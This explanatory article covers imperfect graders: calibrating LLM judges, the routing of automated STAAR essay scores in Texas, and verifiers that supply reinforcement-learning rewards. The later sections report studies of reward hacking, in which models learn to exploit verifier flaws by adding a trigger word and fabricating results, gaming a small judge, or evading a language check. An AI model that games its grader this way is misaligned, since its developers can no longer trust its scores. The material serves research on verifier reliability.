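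The problem is harder when someone chooses answers in order to pass. Suppose each wrong answer has an independent 1% chance of getting a confident pass. Such errors would be rare in a calibration set of ordinary answers, but someone who can privately try 100 different wrong answers on the judge has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. Badshah and colleagues say strategic behaviour by models may weaken SCOPE's guarantee. Calibrating on answers from people paid to fool the judge helps against attempts like theirs, but not against better ones. Random human checks of confident passes are more robust, because nobody submitting an answer can know whether a person will read it.

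Finally, the guarantee applies only to agreement with the labels. In the main tests of *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the labels came from another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with a reference. When the researchers instead counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly, one judge's coverage on Natural Questions at a 15% target fell from 56% to 0%, even though the judge and its verdicts were the same.

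Random errors in the labels mostly make the guarantee too conservative. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge appears to be wrong 3% of the time and can't be certified at a 1% error rate, however many labels are collected. Errors shared by the labels and the judge are more dangerous, because they make the judge's error rate look too low. If both the annotators and the judge are biased toward long answers, they will agree on many wrong verdicts.

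Having several people mark each item reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't remove genuine disagreement. Jung and colleagues collected three to five judgements on each of 600 pairs of chatbot answers. An average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs where the system gave a verdict, compared with 82% on pairs where it abstained. Even on the pairs it kept, a judge that always chose the majority's answer would match a single randomly chosen annotator only about 90% of the time. A deployer with one label per item therefore couldn't certify 95% agreement on pairs like these, however good the judge. Experts can settle the cases where the judge and the label disagree, but they should also re-mark a random sample of the cases where the two agree, because both may be wrong.

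## Texas state tests: sending uncertain essays to human scorers

Texas tests reading and writing every year with STAAR, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness. Pupils commonly meet one of the high school graduation requirements by reaching a minimum score. The state also uses the results to grade schools from A to F. If a campus fails for five years in a row, the education commissioner must close it or replace the district's elected board.

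A 2023 redesign of the Texas state tests multiplied the number of written answers by six or seven, and the Texas Education Agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers that year. The Texas Tribune reported that the agency expected an automated scoring engine to cut that number to fewer than 2,000 and save $15–20 million a year. Pupils wrote about 15.8 million answers in 2024, and the engine alone scored roughly three quarters of them, so the expected saving is about $1.30 to $1.70 per answer that no person reads.

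### How the engine picks answers for people

Cambium Assessment supplies the engine, which has been in use since December 2023. It scores every written answer on the English-language tests, while people score all the Spanish ones. The engine is a scoring program, not a chatbot. It measures features such as grammar, spelling, sentence variety and meaning, and uses thousands of answers that people have already marked to predict the mark a person would give.

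Each reading test has a one-point answer, a two-point answer and an essay. Two readers each give the essay 0–3 for ideas and 0–2 for conventions such as grammar, and the pupil's essay score is the sum, up to 10. The engine imitates the two readers with two models. Suppose one model gives an ideas mark of 1 a 60% chance and a mark of 2 a 40% chance, and the other gives each a 50% chance. The ideas total then has a 30% chance of being 2, a 50% chance of being 3 and a 20% chance of being 4. The engine awards 3, although the chance that the total is 2 or 4 is also 50%.

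A further model predicts whether the engine's score will match the final human score. It is a probit regression:

P(match) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's describe the pattern of the scoring models' outputs, the b's are weights, and Φ is a function based on the bell curve that turns any number into a probability. Cambium fits the weights on answers that both people and the engine have scored. This method is close to the Meta probes for language-model judges, but it uses the engine's outputs instead of its internal activations. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the low-confidence answers are often on the border between two marks.

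The system converts each confidence to a percentile and sends answers below the 10th percentile to a person, rather than applying a threshold to the probability itself. For essays, it puts the confidences for ideas and conventions on a common scale and adds them, so very high confidence in the conventions mark can keep an essay from going to a person even when confidence in the ideas mark is low.

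Human scorers also grade two other groups of answers. The first group has unusual features, such as many words that weren't in the engine's training data or, for essays, a disagreement of more than one mark between the two models. The second is a random tenth of answers. In all three groups, the scorers don't see the engine's score, and their score is the one that counts.

Simple rules give some answers a zero, and no person checks them. Among essays, these include answers of eight words or fewer and answers mostly copied from the passage or the question. In spring 2024, about 10% of essays, and about 16% of third-grade essays, got a zero this way.

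### What happened in spring 2024

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9,690,388 answers on the reading tests. People scored 28.2% of them: 9.6% as part of the random sample, 2.3% because of unusual features and 16.4% because of low confidence.

The low-confidence share is above 10% because two versions of the engine could flag an answer. Cambium built the first version from earlier field tests. After the testing window closed, Cambium refitted the models to answers from that spring and rescored everything. Each version flagged a tenth of the answers, so the share sent to human scorers could range from 10%, if both flagged the same answers, to 20%, if they flagged entirely different ones.

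On one seventh-grade essay, however, the share was 24.3%. If each of the two versions had flagged a tenth of the answers, the total could not have exceeded 20%, so at least one must have flagged more. A percentile cutoff calculated on one set of answers flags a tenth of another set only if the two sets are alike. The answers available for refitting were mostly ones on which two readers had agreed, so the live answers were probably harder to score.

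The table shows how often two scores matched exactly, averaged over the eight tests. The last column is an estimate because the study gives figures for the whole random sample, not for the essays in it that the engine scored with high confidence.

| Kind of answer | Random sample: two people / engine and person | Low confidence: two people / engine and person | Trusted answers: engine and person |
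|---|---|---|---|
| One-point answer | 94% / 96% | 88% / 85% | 98% |
| Two-point answer | 76% / 79% | 69% / 60% | 83% |
| Essay, conventions (0–4) | no comparable figure / 58% | no comparable figure / 38% | 63% |
| Essay, ideas (0–6) | no comparable figure / 54% | no comparable figure / 38% | 58% |

Outside the random sample, about 20% of the two-point answers had low confidence. If the share was the same inside the sample, and the engine matched human scorers on 60% of the low-confidence answers and 79% overall, then it must have matched them on about 83% of the rest.

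The confidence model clearly works, in the sense that the engine agrees with human scorers much less often on the answers the model flags. The difference in agreement between flagged and unflagged answers is larger than for most of the language models that graded science answers. But human scorers also agree with each other less on the flagged answers, so the human score for a borderline answer depends partly on who reads it.

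Essay scores look much worse than the others partly because there are more possible totals. Most mismatches were by one point. By the same kind of estimate, about 8% of trusted scores for ideas were at least two points away from the human score.

### A fixed workload and an unknown error rate

A percentile threshold makes hiring easier to plan, because the agency knows roughly how many answers people will have to read. But if the questions get harder or the engine gets worse, about the same number of answers still go to people, and the extra errors stay among the trusted scores. The agency seems to treat the workload as the target. The study discusses whether to stop using the first version's flags and, if so, whether to keep the human share at 25% by raising the confidence threshold or enlarging the random sample.

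The table shows that using nearly the same rule for every question leaves a disagreement rate of about 2% among trusted one-point answers and 17% among trusted two-point answers. On the ninth-grade one-point question, 75,321 low-confidence answers went to human scorers, although the engine matched the human score on 95.1% of them. Two human scorers matched each other on 94.6%, so it's hard to see what the reviews achieved. A threshold set to meet a target error rate would have moved much of that effort to the two-point answers.

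That wouldn't necessarily have improved the two-point scores, though. By the same estimate, two people agreed on only about 77% of the trusted two-point answers, while the engine and a person agreed on 83%. Replacing the engine's score with one reader's could add as much noise as it removes. Human scorers are most useful where people are clearly more consistent than the engine. On the tenth-grade two-point question, for example, two people agreed on 77% of low-confidence answers, while the engine and a person agreed on only 60%.

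### What the random tenth adds

The random tenth of answers sent to human scorers shows how well the engine scores overall. It includes answers the engine scored confidently, none were chosen because their scores looked wrong, and it catches scores that are too high as well as too low. The low-confidence answers can't show this because they are the ones the engine is expected to get wrong. The random sample has around 39,000 answers per short question, enough to measure agreement between the engine and human scorers to within about half a percentage point. The human marks from this sample are also used to refit the engine.

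The random sample can be used to check the complaint that the engine gives too many zeros. On all eight essay prompts in the sample, the engine gave zero for ideas less often than people did. In fifth grade, it gave zero to 38% of essays, compared with 47% for people. The sample can also be split by group. On two-point answers, the engine matched the human score 78.4% of the time for pupils still learning English and 78.1% of the time for white pupils.

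However, the audit seems to leave out the answers that got a zero by rule, since the random share was smallest on the essays with the most of these zeros. Most of the zeros are probably right because the rules are simple, but reading a random sample of them would take little work.

The engine's pass mark is also lenient. For short answers, its exact agreement with people may be up to 5.25 points lower than people's agreement with each other. Every question passed on the random sample, including a fourth-grade one where two people agreed on only 68% of answers and the engine agreed with a person on 72%. Comparing these rates is a reasonable way to test whether the engine can replace a human reader, but it doesn't show that either is accurate enough to decide whether a pupil passes. Cambium also evaluated its own engine, although the detailed tables let readers check many of its conclusions.

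### What the appeals show

School districts and parents who doubt a score can ask for a person to rescore the test. The state charges $50 but waives the fee if the score goes up. In spring 2024 the state received 2,758 requests to rescore written answers on reading tests. Requests rose to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to a Texas Tribune story published by KSAT. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, 58% of them originally given by the computer and 42% by people.

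The engine gives far more than 58% of the scores, so the 58% isn't good evidence against it. If its share in 2026 was the same as in 2024, about 72%, then a score given by a person was nearly twice as likely to be raised on appeal as one given by the engine. This isn't good evidence against the human scorers either, because the system sends them the hardest answers, including borderline ones on which the next reader may disagree. A fair comparison would require knowing how many appeals concerned each kind of score and how hard the answers were.

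The success rate is also hard to interpret. About 21% of the 2026 requests led to a higher score. The Dallas Morning News reported a rate of 28% for 2025, with some reviews still to come (*Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, 2025). Because a review can't lower a score, any change looks like a corrected error, even if the scorers simply disagreed.

The spring 2024 figures give a rough idea of how often rescoring would raise a mark by chance. Two human scorers disagreed on 24% of two-point answers, and neither tended to be more generous, so a new scorer would give a higher mark about 12% of the time. By the same reasoning, a new scorer would raise about 3% of one-point answers and 18% of ideas marks. If these chances were independent and the state kept every increase, about 30% of randomly chosen tests would gain at least one point. A success rate of 21% or 28% would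 therefore not be surprising even if the engine had no fault.

Districts don't choose tests at random, though. They can pick essays that teachers think deserve a higher score, which should raise the success rate, or pupils whose extra point would help the school's rating, which won't necessarily raise it. The success rate probably fell in 2026 partly because districts sent in many more tests, and partly because a new automatic review, described below, had already covered some of the tests most likely to succeed.

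The third-grade results in 2025 are harder to attribute to chance. About 70% of the third-grade tests that districts across the state submitted for rescoring got a higher score. In Dallas, 85% of roughly 450 tests did, and nearly 40% rose by four points or more on the ten-point scale. Either teachers were very good at finding badly marked essays, or something had gone wrong with that year's third-grade scoring. Dallas's superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, asked what had happened in third grade. The random sample for that essay would show whether the engine had marked third-graders lower than people did, which can't be determined from appeals. In the 2024 sample, which used a different essay, the engine gave full marks for conventions to 9% of third-graders, while human scorers gave them to 16%.

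The state points out that fewer than 0.5% of written answers on the 2026 reading tests had their scores changed. This figure is too low to use as an error rate, and the success rate of appeals is too high, because districts asked for a review of only about 2% of the tests and nobody looked for mistakes in most of the others.

One set of corrections, in September 2026, gave about 27,200 pupils extra credit for answers in which they typed a number, a word or a short phrase. The scoring engine had graded none of these answers, according to an agency spokesperson quoted in the Texas Tribune's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve*. The original rules were too narrow for some of the answers. For example, the spokesperson said experts might accept "ferst" where the right answer was "first".

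### The lawsuit

The dispute over the engine began with its first results, in December 2023, when the share of zeros on written answers rose. The superintendent of Lewisville's schools reported a drastic increase in her district. The agency replied that most pupils who test in December are retaking the exam after a low score. It also said that the redesign allowed zeros for incoherent answers, while previously only blank answers got zero.

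In August 2024, five districts sued to stop the state from publishing its A–F ratings, and 28 more joined them. The districts argued, among other things, that the new grading tool had caused low reading scores (The Texas Tribune, 2024). Administrators testified about results they couldn't explain and about the many tests that received higher marks when rescored. A trial judge blocked the ratings.

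The Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed this in July 2025, in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District*. The state had brought experts in educational measurement, including Andrew Ho of Harvard, who testified that automated scoring does better than a second human reader would. He attributed the low results to a real decline in achievement. The districts had brought no expert, and the court held that doubts from experienced administrators were not evidence that the scoring was invalid.

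The judges also pointed out that when a person changes the engine's score on appeal, this shows that the two disagreed, but not which was right. The state's evidence has the same limit, because the random sample also measures only agreement with people.

The court didn't rule on how accurate the engine is. It dismissed the case because the commissioner is immune from suit unless he breaks the law, and the law doesn't require human grading. It leaves the question of whether the tests are valid to a committee of experts that advises the state. Ho sits on this committee, which the court considered independent. One judge would have allowed the ratings to be published but let the districts seek more evidence about the scoring. The majority refused, partly because the request could have involved millions of test answers.

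Michelle Rinehart, the superintendent in Alpine, a small district in West Texas, made a better complaint. An agency official had told her that scores change on rescoring because essay marking naturally varies, whether a person or the engine does it. She accepted that, but objected that the rating system treats the scores as exact. A one-point difference between two readers can decide whether a pupil passes, even if neither has made an obvious mistake.

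### Routing by consequence

Texas now has a second way of choosing essays for human scorers. STAAR sorts pupils into four performance levels, and if a pupil's total is one point short of the next level, the state automatically has a person rescore the essay at no charge. House Bill 8, which replaces STAAR from 2027–28, makes these reviews compulsory from that school year. The Texas Education Agency started them early, with the December 2025 tests, as it announced in *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

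The two kinds of routing pick different essays. Suppose one pupil's essay has a 50% chance of a wrong score, but the pupil is so far from any boundary that an error of a point or two would not change the performance level. Another pupil's essay has only a 20% chance of a wrong score, but the pupil is one point short of the next level. Routing by confidence would send only the first essay to a person. If half of the possible errors on the second essay are scores that are too low, a perfect review would have a 10% chance of moving that pupil up a level. At $1.50 per reading, the review is worth it if the wrong level does more than $15 of harm, and a needless remedial class surely does more than that.

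Chow's rule would combine the two kinds of routing by weighting errors differently for each pupil. Texas instead applies the two criteria separately, so an essay can go to a human scorer because its score is uncertain, even if little depends on it, or because the pupil is near a boundary, even if the essay's score is clear. The boundary criterion still targets the right part of the test, since it covers only essays, where scores vary the most.

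It also takes a lot of reading. Northside, a large district in San Antonio, told KSAT that the automatic process affected 23% of its reading tests in grades 3–8. If that rate held across the 3.2 million reading tests in spring 2026, the process would affect about 740,000 essays. In spring 2024, people scored about 942,000 essays for all reasons combined.

The rule corrects only errors that leave a pupil below a level they should have reached. Suppose 1,000 pupils are one point short of a level and another 1,000 have just reached it, and a second reading would raise a quarter of the essays in each group and lower a quarter. The rule lifts 250 pupils to the next level but leaves in place the 250 who would have dropped below it. That is defensible if failing a pupil wrongly is worse than passing one wrongly. But more pupils reach each level than would with a single reading, so results from before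 and after the change aren't quite comparable.

Districts had been doing something similar with their own appeals. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests in 2026 and estimated that these appeals and the automatic reviews together had improved the ratings of five campuses. Northside used a statistical model to find campuses where rescoring might help, then submitted 60 tests from one of them. Three pupils moved up a level. Once the state was reviewing the tests of pupils who were one point short, another district began submitting the tests of pupils who were two points short.

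Automatic reviews help pupils whose district wouldn't pay for an appeal. The principal of a Dallas high school told The Dallas Morning News that few parents there would risk $50 on an appeal. Seven of his pupils had gone from failing to passing their English exam after the district appealed for them.

A drawback of these reviews is that they come last, because the state can't tell who is one point short until it has scored the whole test, whereas uncertain answers can go to human scorers as soon as the engine has scored them. For the December 2025 tests, the Texas Education Agency (2026) told districts that they would get incomplete data for the affected pupils on January 15 and a complete file on January 23.

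The automatic reviews could also provide better evidence than the appeals, because districts don't select the essays for having scores that look wrong. The Texas Education Agency's *Additional STAAR Reports* describes a report that gives districts the original and new score of every essay reviewed. If the state published the totals, split by whether the engine or a person gave the first score and by how confident the engine was, readers could see how often a second reading changes each kind of score near a boundary, where a single point matters most.

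## Graders that supply rewards in training

When a grader supplies rewards in model training, its scores shape the answers it will grade next, so a wrong score can affect later answers. This differs from essay scoring in Texas, where pupils finish their essays before the engine scores them and a wrong score doesn't change what they wrote.

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which DeepSeek-R1 popularised in 2025. A model writes several answers to each problem, a verifier passes or fails them, and training makes the passed answers more likely and the failed ones less likely. The verifier may be a program that compares the final number with an answer key, a set of tests for computer code, or a language model acting as a judge. It always checks whether an answer is right, so a false positive here is a wrong answer that passes.

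Many training methods compare each answer with the others in its group, meaning the other answers to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0. Suppose a model writes four answers and only the right one passes. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If the verifier also passes one of the wrong answers, both passed answers get +1 and the other two get −1. Training then reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right one, and reinforces the right one less than it would have without the error. If all four pass, every advantage is 0 and the four answers have no effect on the model.

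### Why false passes multiply

Training changes the false-positive rate, here the share of wrong answers that pass, because it changes which wrong answers the model gives. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are right, 4% are wrong but have some feature that makes the verifier pass them, and 76% are wrong and fail. Before training, the false-positive rate is 4/80, or 5%. If each round of training doubles the odds of a passed answer relative to a failed one, the rate after one round is 8/84, or about 9.5%.

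| Round | Answers that pass | Answers that are right | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 72% | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 91% | 76% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 83% | 98% |

The rate reaches 98% because training removes the wrong answers that the verifier catches and keeps the ones it misses. It is the share of wrong answers that pass, not the share of all answers that are wrong. Accuracy is much higher than at the start, but it can't rise above 83% because the verifier now passes nearly everything, right or wrong.

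If the verifier's errors were random instead, and it passed a random 5% of wrong answers, the false-positive rate would stay at 5% and accuracy in this simple model would reach 99% by round 10. Right answers would always pass, so every kind of wrong answer would be rewarded less often than right answers and its share would shrink.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) shows in a toy experiment how optimising against a faulty grader can amplify its errors. A simple search repeatedly kept and varied the maths answers that a faulty checker passed. By the end, that checker passed 97% of the answers, while a stricter one passed 15%. When the stricter checker supplied the reward instead, both checkers passed 76%.

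The rate can also rise because a better model makes mistakes that are harder to spot. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. One of these, *Variation in Verification* (2026), found that a verifier without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. That comparison used finished models. Gupta and Joshi caution that nobody has directly measured how much such audits understate the exploitable false passes real verifiers give during training.

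People can get some language-model judges to pass wrong answers, and a model in training can find the same weaknesses by trial and error. Gupta and Joshi report that in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026), five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed on maths problems. Retraining the judge on the weaknesses already found cut the average number of false passes during training from 655 to 42, but a fresh search still found new weaknesses.

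### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

With a real verifier, it is hard to tell which error caused which effect. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) avoided this by starting with a perfect verifier and adding one error at a time. The problems were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they could always compute the true accuracy and the false-positive rate. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 sums per step. With the perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

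One planted error was a tolerance that made the checker also pass answers close to the right one. If the right answer is 79.637 and the tolerance is 10%, anything from about 71.7 to 87.6 passes. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then passed, so the model had few differences in reward to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off below that of the clean run.

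The researchers then halved the tolerance, keeping only the part above the right answer or only the part below it. This checker passed fewer wrong answers, so its initial false-positive rate was lower. Yet the rate again rose close to 1, and accuracy ended up worse than with the two-sided tolerance, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided error pushes the model towards overestimating or underestimating. With a two-sided tolerance, a model that can't do the sum exactly still does best by aiming at the right answer. If only overestimates pass, it does better by aiming too high, and training reinforces this.

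Another planted error made the checker pass any answer containing a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". Adding "Certainly" at the start of an answer doesn't interfere with the arithmetic, but with "python" the model began to write something like computer code, followed by a made-up result. Early in training, an honest attempt was right about one time in five, while an answer with "python" passed every time, so within most groups training discouraged the honest attempts.

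To see whether this explanation held for other phrases, Egashira and colleagues measured two things before training. One was how often the phrase appeared in the model's answers, and the other was a quantity they call conditional advantage:

conditional advantage = average advantage, under the perfect checker, of the answers that contain the phrase

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse because the answers containing them were worse than average. Common phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually made accuracy level off too early. Rare phrases mattered less. They could spread if they appeared in good answers but tended to die out if they appeared in bad ones.

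A developer who suspects a particular error could use the same two measurements as a warning. But the measurements require the true marks for a sample of answers, and they don't reveal errors nobody has thought of.

Using the perfect checker on every tenth step turned most of the early plateaus into delays. Preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the false-positive rate usually still rose to 1, because the model kept the habit that earned a pass and combined it with correct arithmetic. A high false-positive rate during training therefore shows that the verifier has stopped working, but the damage depends on what else the model is learning from.

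The experiment shows that a low initial false-positive rate doesn't rule out a collapse. It used small models, one kind of sum, and errors that the researchers invented, so it doesn't measure how often real verifiers have errors like "python".

### When noisy rewards do little harm

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a much more reassuring result on short Python problems, using unit tests as the verifier. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for a randomly chosen share of the groups. Over the last two common evaluations, Qwen3-8B scored within 1 percentage point of the clean run when they reversed up to 20% of groups. Its score was about 2 points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. The 1-point estimate is imprecise, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

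The tolerance has a simple explanation. Reversing every verdict in a group changes the sign of every advantage and nothing else. If this happens with probability p, the average signal is:

(1 − p) × clean signal − p × clean signal = (1 − 2p) × clean signal

At 20% noise, 60% of the signal remains, and its direction is still correct. Reversing the results for individual answers is worse than reversing them for whole groups because it changes which answers look best within a group. At 10% noise, the model's best score averaged 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with group reversals, compared with 0.900 without noise.

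The experiment can't settle whether false passes do more harm than false fails, and Plesner and colleagues say so. When they gave the two errors different rates, they still applied each error to a whole group of answers. If every wrong answer in a group passes, or every right answer fails, all the group's answers get the same reward and the group has no effect on training. Swapping the two rates therefore changes the training signal only through small effects of a penalty for bad formatting. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising developers to put precision first, which would mean avoiding false passes, but Plesner and colleagues disclaim any such general preference.

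*Rate or Fate?* (Rad and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison of false passes and false fails. In its theory, when errors are random, the speed of learning depends on sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a quantity called J, and training makes the model worse if J is below zero. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of the paper, two noisy verifiers with the same J of 0.3 led to scores of 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 for a clean verifier. False passes were somewhat more harmful, but scores came nowhere near collapsing.

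The results probably differ because the kinds of error differed. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, not on the problem or the wording. A systematic error depends on some feature of the problem or the answer, which a model may learn to produce or avoid. Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors each time a problem came up, so there was no pattern to learn, and they state that their tests don't cover lasting blind spots. The arithmetic study directly supports this explanation, because it also tested random errors and found that, at rates of 20% and 50%, they mostly just slowed training.

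Two further runs by Plesner and colleagues used real judges in place of the unit tests. The model's score peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's marks kept rising. The model seems to have learned to get high marks from the smaller judge instead of solving the problems. However, there was only one run per judge, and the marks came from training problems while the scores came from other problems.

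Systematic false passes don't always increase during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a model trained on Python problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. The tests inflated training rewards by about 8 points, but accuracy on other problems hardly changed, and false passes did not become more common over 800 steps. Training can reinforce an error only if the model can produce it often enough.

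Random noise can also be harmful. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (2025), another study in the review, reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0%, against 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so the field's confidence about noise rests heavily on one family of models.

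### The cost of false fails

A strict verifier gives fewer false passes but fails more correct answers. Failing correct answers is usually the safer mistake in training, because a model can learn to avoid these failures. When Egashira and colleagues made their checker fail every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. OLMo got around the language detector by repeating English words. But if a verifier fails every answer in a subject, the model has no passed answers in that subject to learn from.

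Graders often fail correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, *TinyV* (2026) audited 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had failed and found that 38.5% were correct, most often written in an unexpected language, format or notation. Correcting those verdicts during training raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, try to correct for both errors without changing the verifier. If f is the false-pass rate and m is the false-fail rate, they replace each reward with:

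corrected reward = (reward − f) ÷ (1 − f − m)

With f at 10% and m at 20%, a pass counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 1, and a wrong answer's is 0, as with a perfect verifier. The formula only works if the rates are known and stay the same for all answers, and this condition fails when the model learns to exploit an error in the verifier. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate, since it mainly makes each training step larger.

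Another correction needs only the false-fail rate, m, which a cheap language model estimates by rechecking a sample of the failed answers. Each pass then gets a weight of m and each fail a weight of m − 1. Across six maths benchmarks, this raised the average scores of four small models by 1.4 to 2.4 points over training on the rule-based verdicts alone. This useful gain may not come entirely from correcting false fails, because the weights also change how much the model learns from passes and fails. With m at 20%, a pass has a weight of 0.2 and a fail −0.8, so the model learns mostly from failed answers.

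Simply giving credit to answers that the rules failed but the second model accepted did less well. Three of the four models scored lower this way than with the rule-based verdicts alone, perhaps because the second model also passed some wrong answers. All four scored lower when a language-model judge supplied all the rewards than when the rules did. For the smallest Llama model, rule-based rewards raised the average score from 12.6 to 15.9, while the judge's rewards lowered it to 8.7.

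### The trade in measured verifiers

Gupta and Joshi collect the error rates of many verifiers. The rates for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that scores maths answers, come from *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri and colleagues, 2026). The other two pairs come from Cai and colleagues and apply to MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The last column is calculated for a model that gets 20% of its answers right.

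| Verifier | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 12% |
| Language-model verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 62% |

The reward model and the language-model verifier have similar values of J, 0.59 and 0.50, so the theory of random errors predicts that they would train a model at similar speeds. But of 1,000 answers, 200 of them right, the reward model passes about 122 right answers and 16 wrong ones. The language-model verifier passes 168 right and 269 wrong, so most of the answers it reinforces early in training are wrong.

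The two rows aren't quite comparable. El Mansouri and colleagues made the wrong answers for the reward model's test by corrupting right ones, and such errors may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes. A 2.0% false-pass rate doesn't guarantee safety, because the wrong answers that pass could all share a feature that training can make more common. The rule-based checker is the obvious choice for a problem with a clear answer key, but many tasks don't have one.

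A stricter setting can also produce fewer false passes because it parses fewer answers. In a small replay by Ray, one maths checker passed 10 of 60 wrong answers and a stricter one passed none. But the stricter checker could parse only 76% of the answers, compared with 90% for the other.

### Trusting only the fails

For some verifiers, a fail is much more reliable than a pass. A program that gives the wrong output on one correct test is certainly faulty, but a program that passes a handful of tests may still fail others. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this difference before training. The figures below are for answers by Qwen3-4B.

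| Task and verifier | Fails that were correct | Passes that were wrong | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (TACO), public tests | 100% | 65% | 88% |
| Programming (CodeContests), public tests | 100% | 21% | 91% |
| Logic puzzles, checks of basic constraints | 100% | 73% | 35% |
| Olympiad maths, the model checks itself | 96% | 46% | 13% |

Their method makes failed answers less likely and never directly reinforces passed ones. The risk is that the model moves from one bad answer to another. To limit this, the penalty fades once a failed answer has become less likely than it was in the original model. The penalty is also multiplied by the share of the group that passed. If 4 of 16 answers pass, the 12 failed ones each get a quarter of the full penalty. If none pass, the penalty is zero, because the group gives no indication of what a better answer would be.

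Over the five benchmarks, the untrained 4B model solved an average of 46.9% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts. Ordinary training raised this to 48.9% and negative-only training to 52.9%. On an 8B model the gain over ordinary training was about the same. The advantage on CodeContests grew with more attempts:

| CodeContests, problems solved | First attempt | At least one of 16 | At least one of 512 |
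|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| Ordinary training | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Negative-only training | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

Ordinary training is far ahead on the first attempt, however, even though a fifth of the passes were wrong when it started. It is the better choice for a deployer who uses the model's first answer. Negative-only training is useful only to someone who can run many attempts and recognise the right one, which is hard if the public tests are the only check. Solving a problem once in 512 attempts shows that the model hasn't lost the ability, so negative-only training might be a good starting point for later training with a better verifier, though Xu and colleagues didn't test that.

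Training on fails alone also requires the fails to stay reliable as the model improves. AceMath-7B-RM would be a poor choice because it fails 39.2% of right answers. When the model being trained is right 20% of the time, only 9% of the fails would be mistakes. When it is right 80% of the time, 62% would be, and training on them would mostly suppress right answers. It would make more sense to trust this grader's passes.

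### Dropping uncertain answers

A verifier used in training can abstain instead of giving every answer a verdict. Nobody is waiting for the grade of a practice answer, so the training program can drop the answer from the batch rather than send it to a person. The cost of abstaining is then the computing time spent on the answer, not a reviewer's wages, and by Chow's rule a lower cost justifies a stricter threshold for giving a verdict.

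Dropping an uncertain answer from training has a different effect from failing it. Suppose a verifier passes one of four answers and fails another, both with high confidence, but has low confidence about the remaining two. If the uncertain answers count as fails, the passed answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so training discourages the uncertain answers even if they are right. If they are dropped, the passed answer gets +1, the failed answer gets −1 and the uncertain answers have no effect.

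Dropping answers that the verifier is unsure about could cause problems in training. Verifiers tend to be least reliable on hard problems. In *Variation in Verification*, as Gupta and Joshi summarise it, a verifier rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. If the verifier were also less confident on hard problems, dropping uncertain answers would leave mostly easy ones in the batch, where the model has least to learn. Training would also discourage answers that clearly fail but not ones that leave the verifier unsure, so the model might drift towards vague or unreadable answers. A developer could detect this drift from a fall in coverage during training.

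The larger weakness is that wrong answers the grader confidently passes stay in the batch. Even a threshold with a statistical guarantee doesn't prevent this for long, because each round of training changes the answers being graded. If the grader confidently passes any kind of wrong answer, training can make that kind more common.

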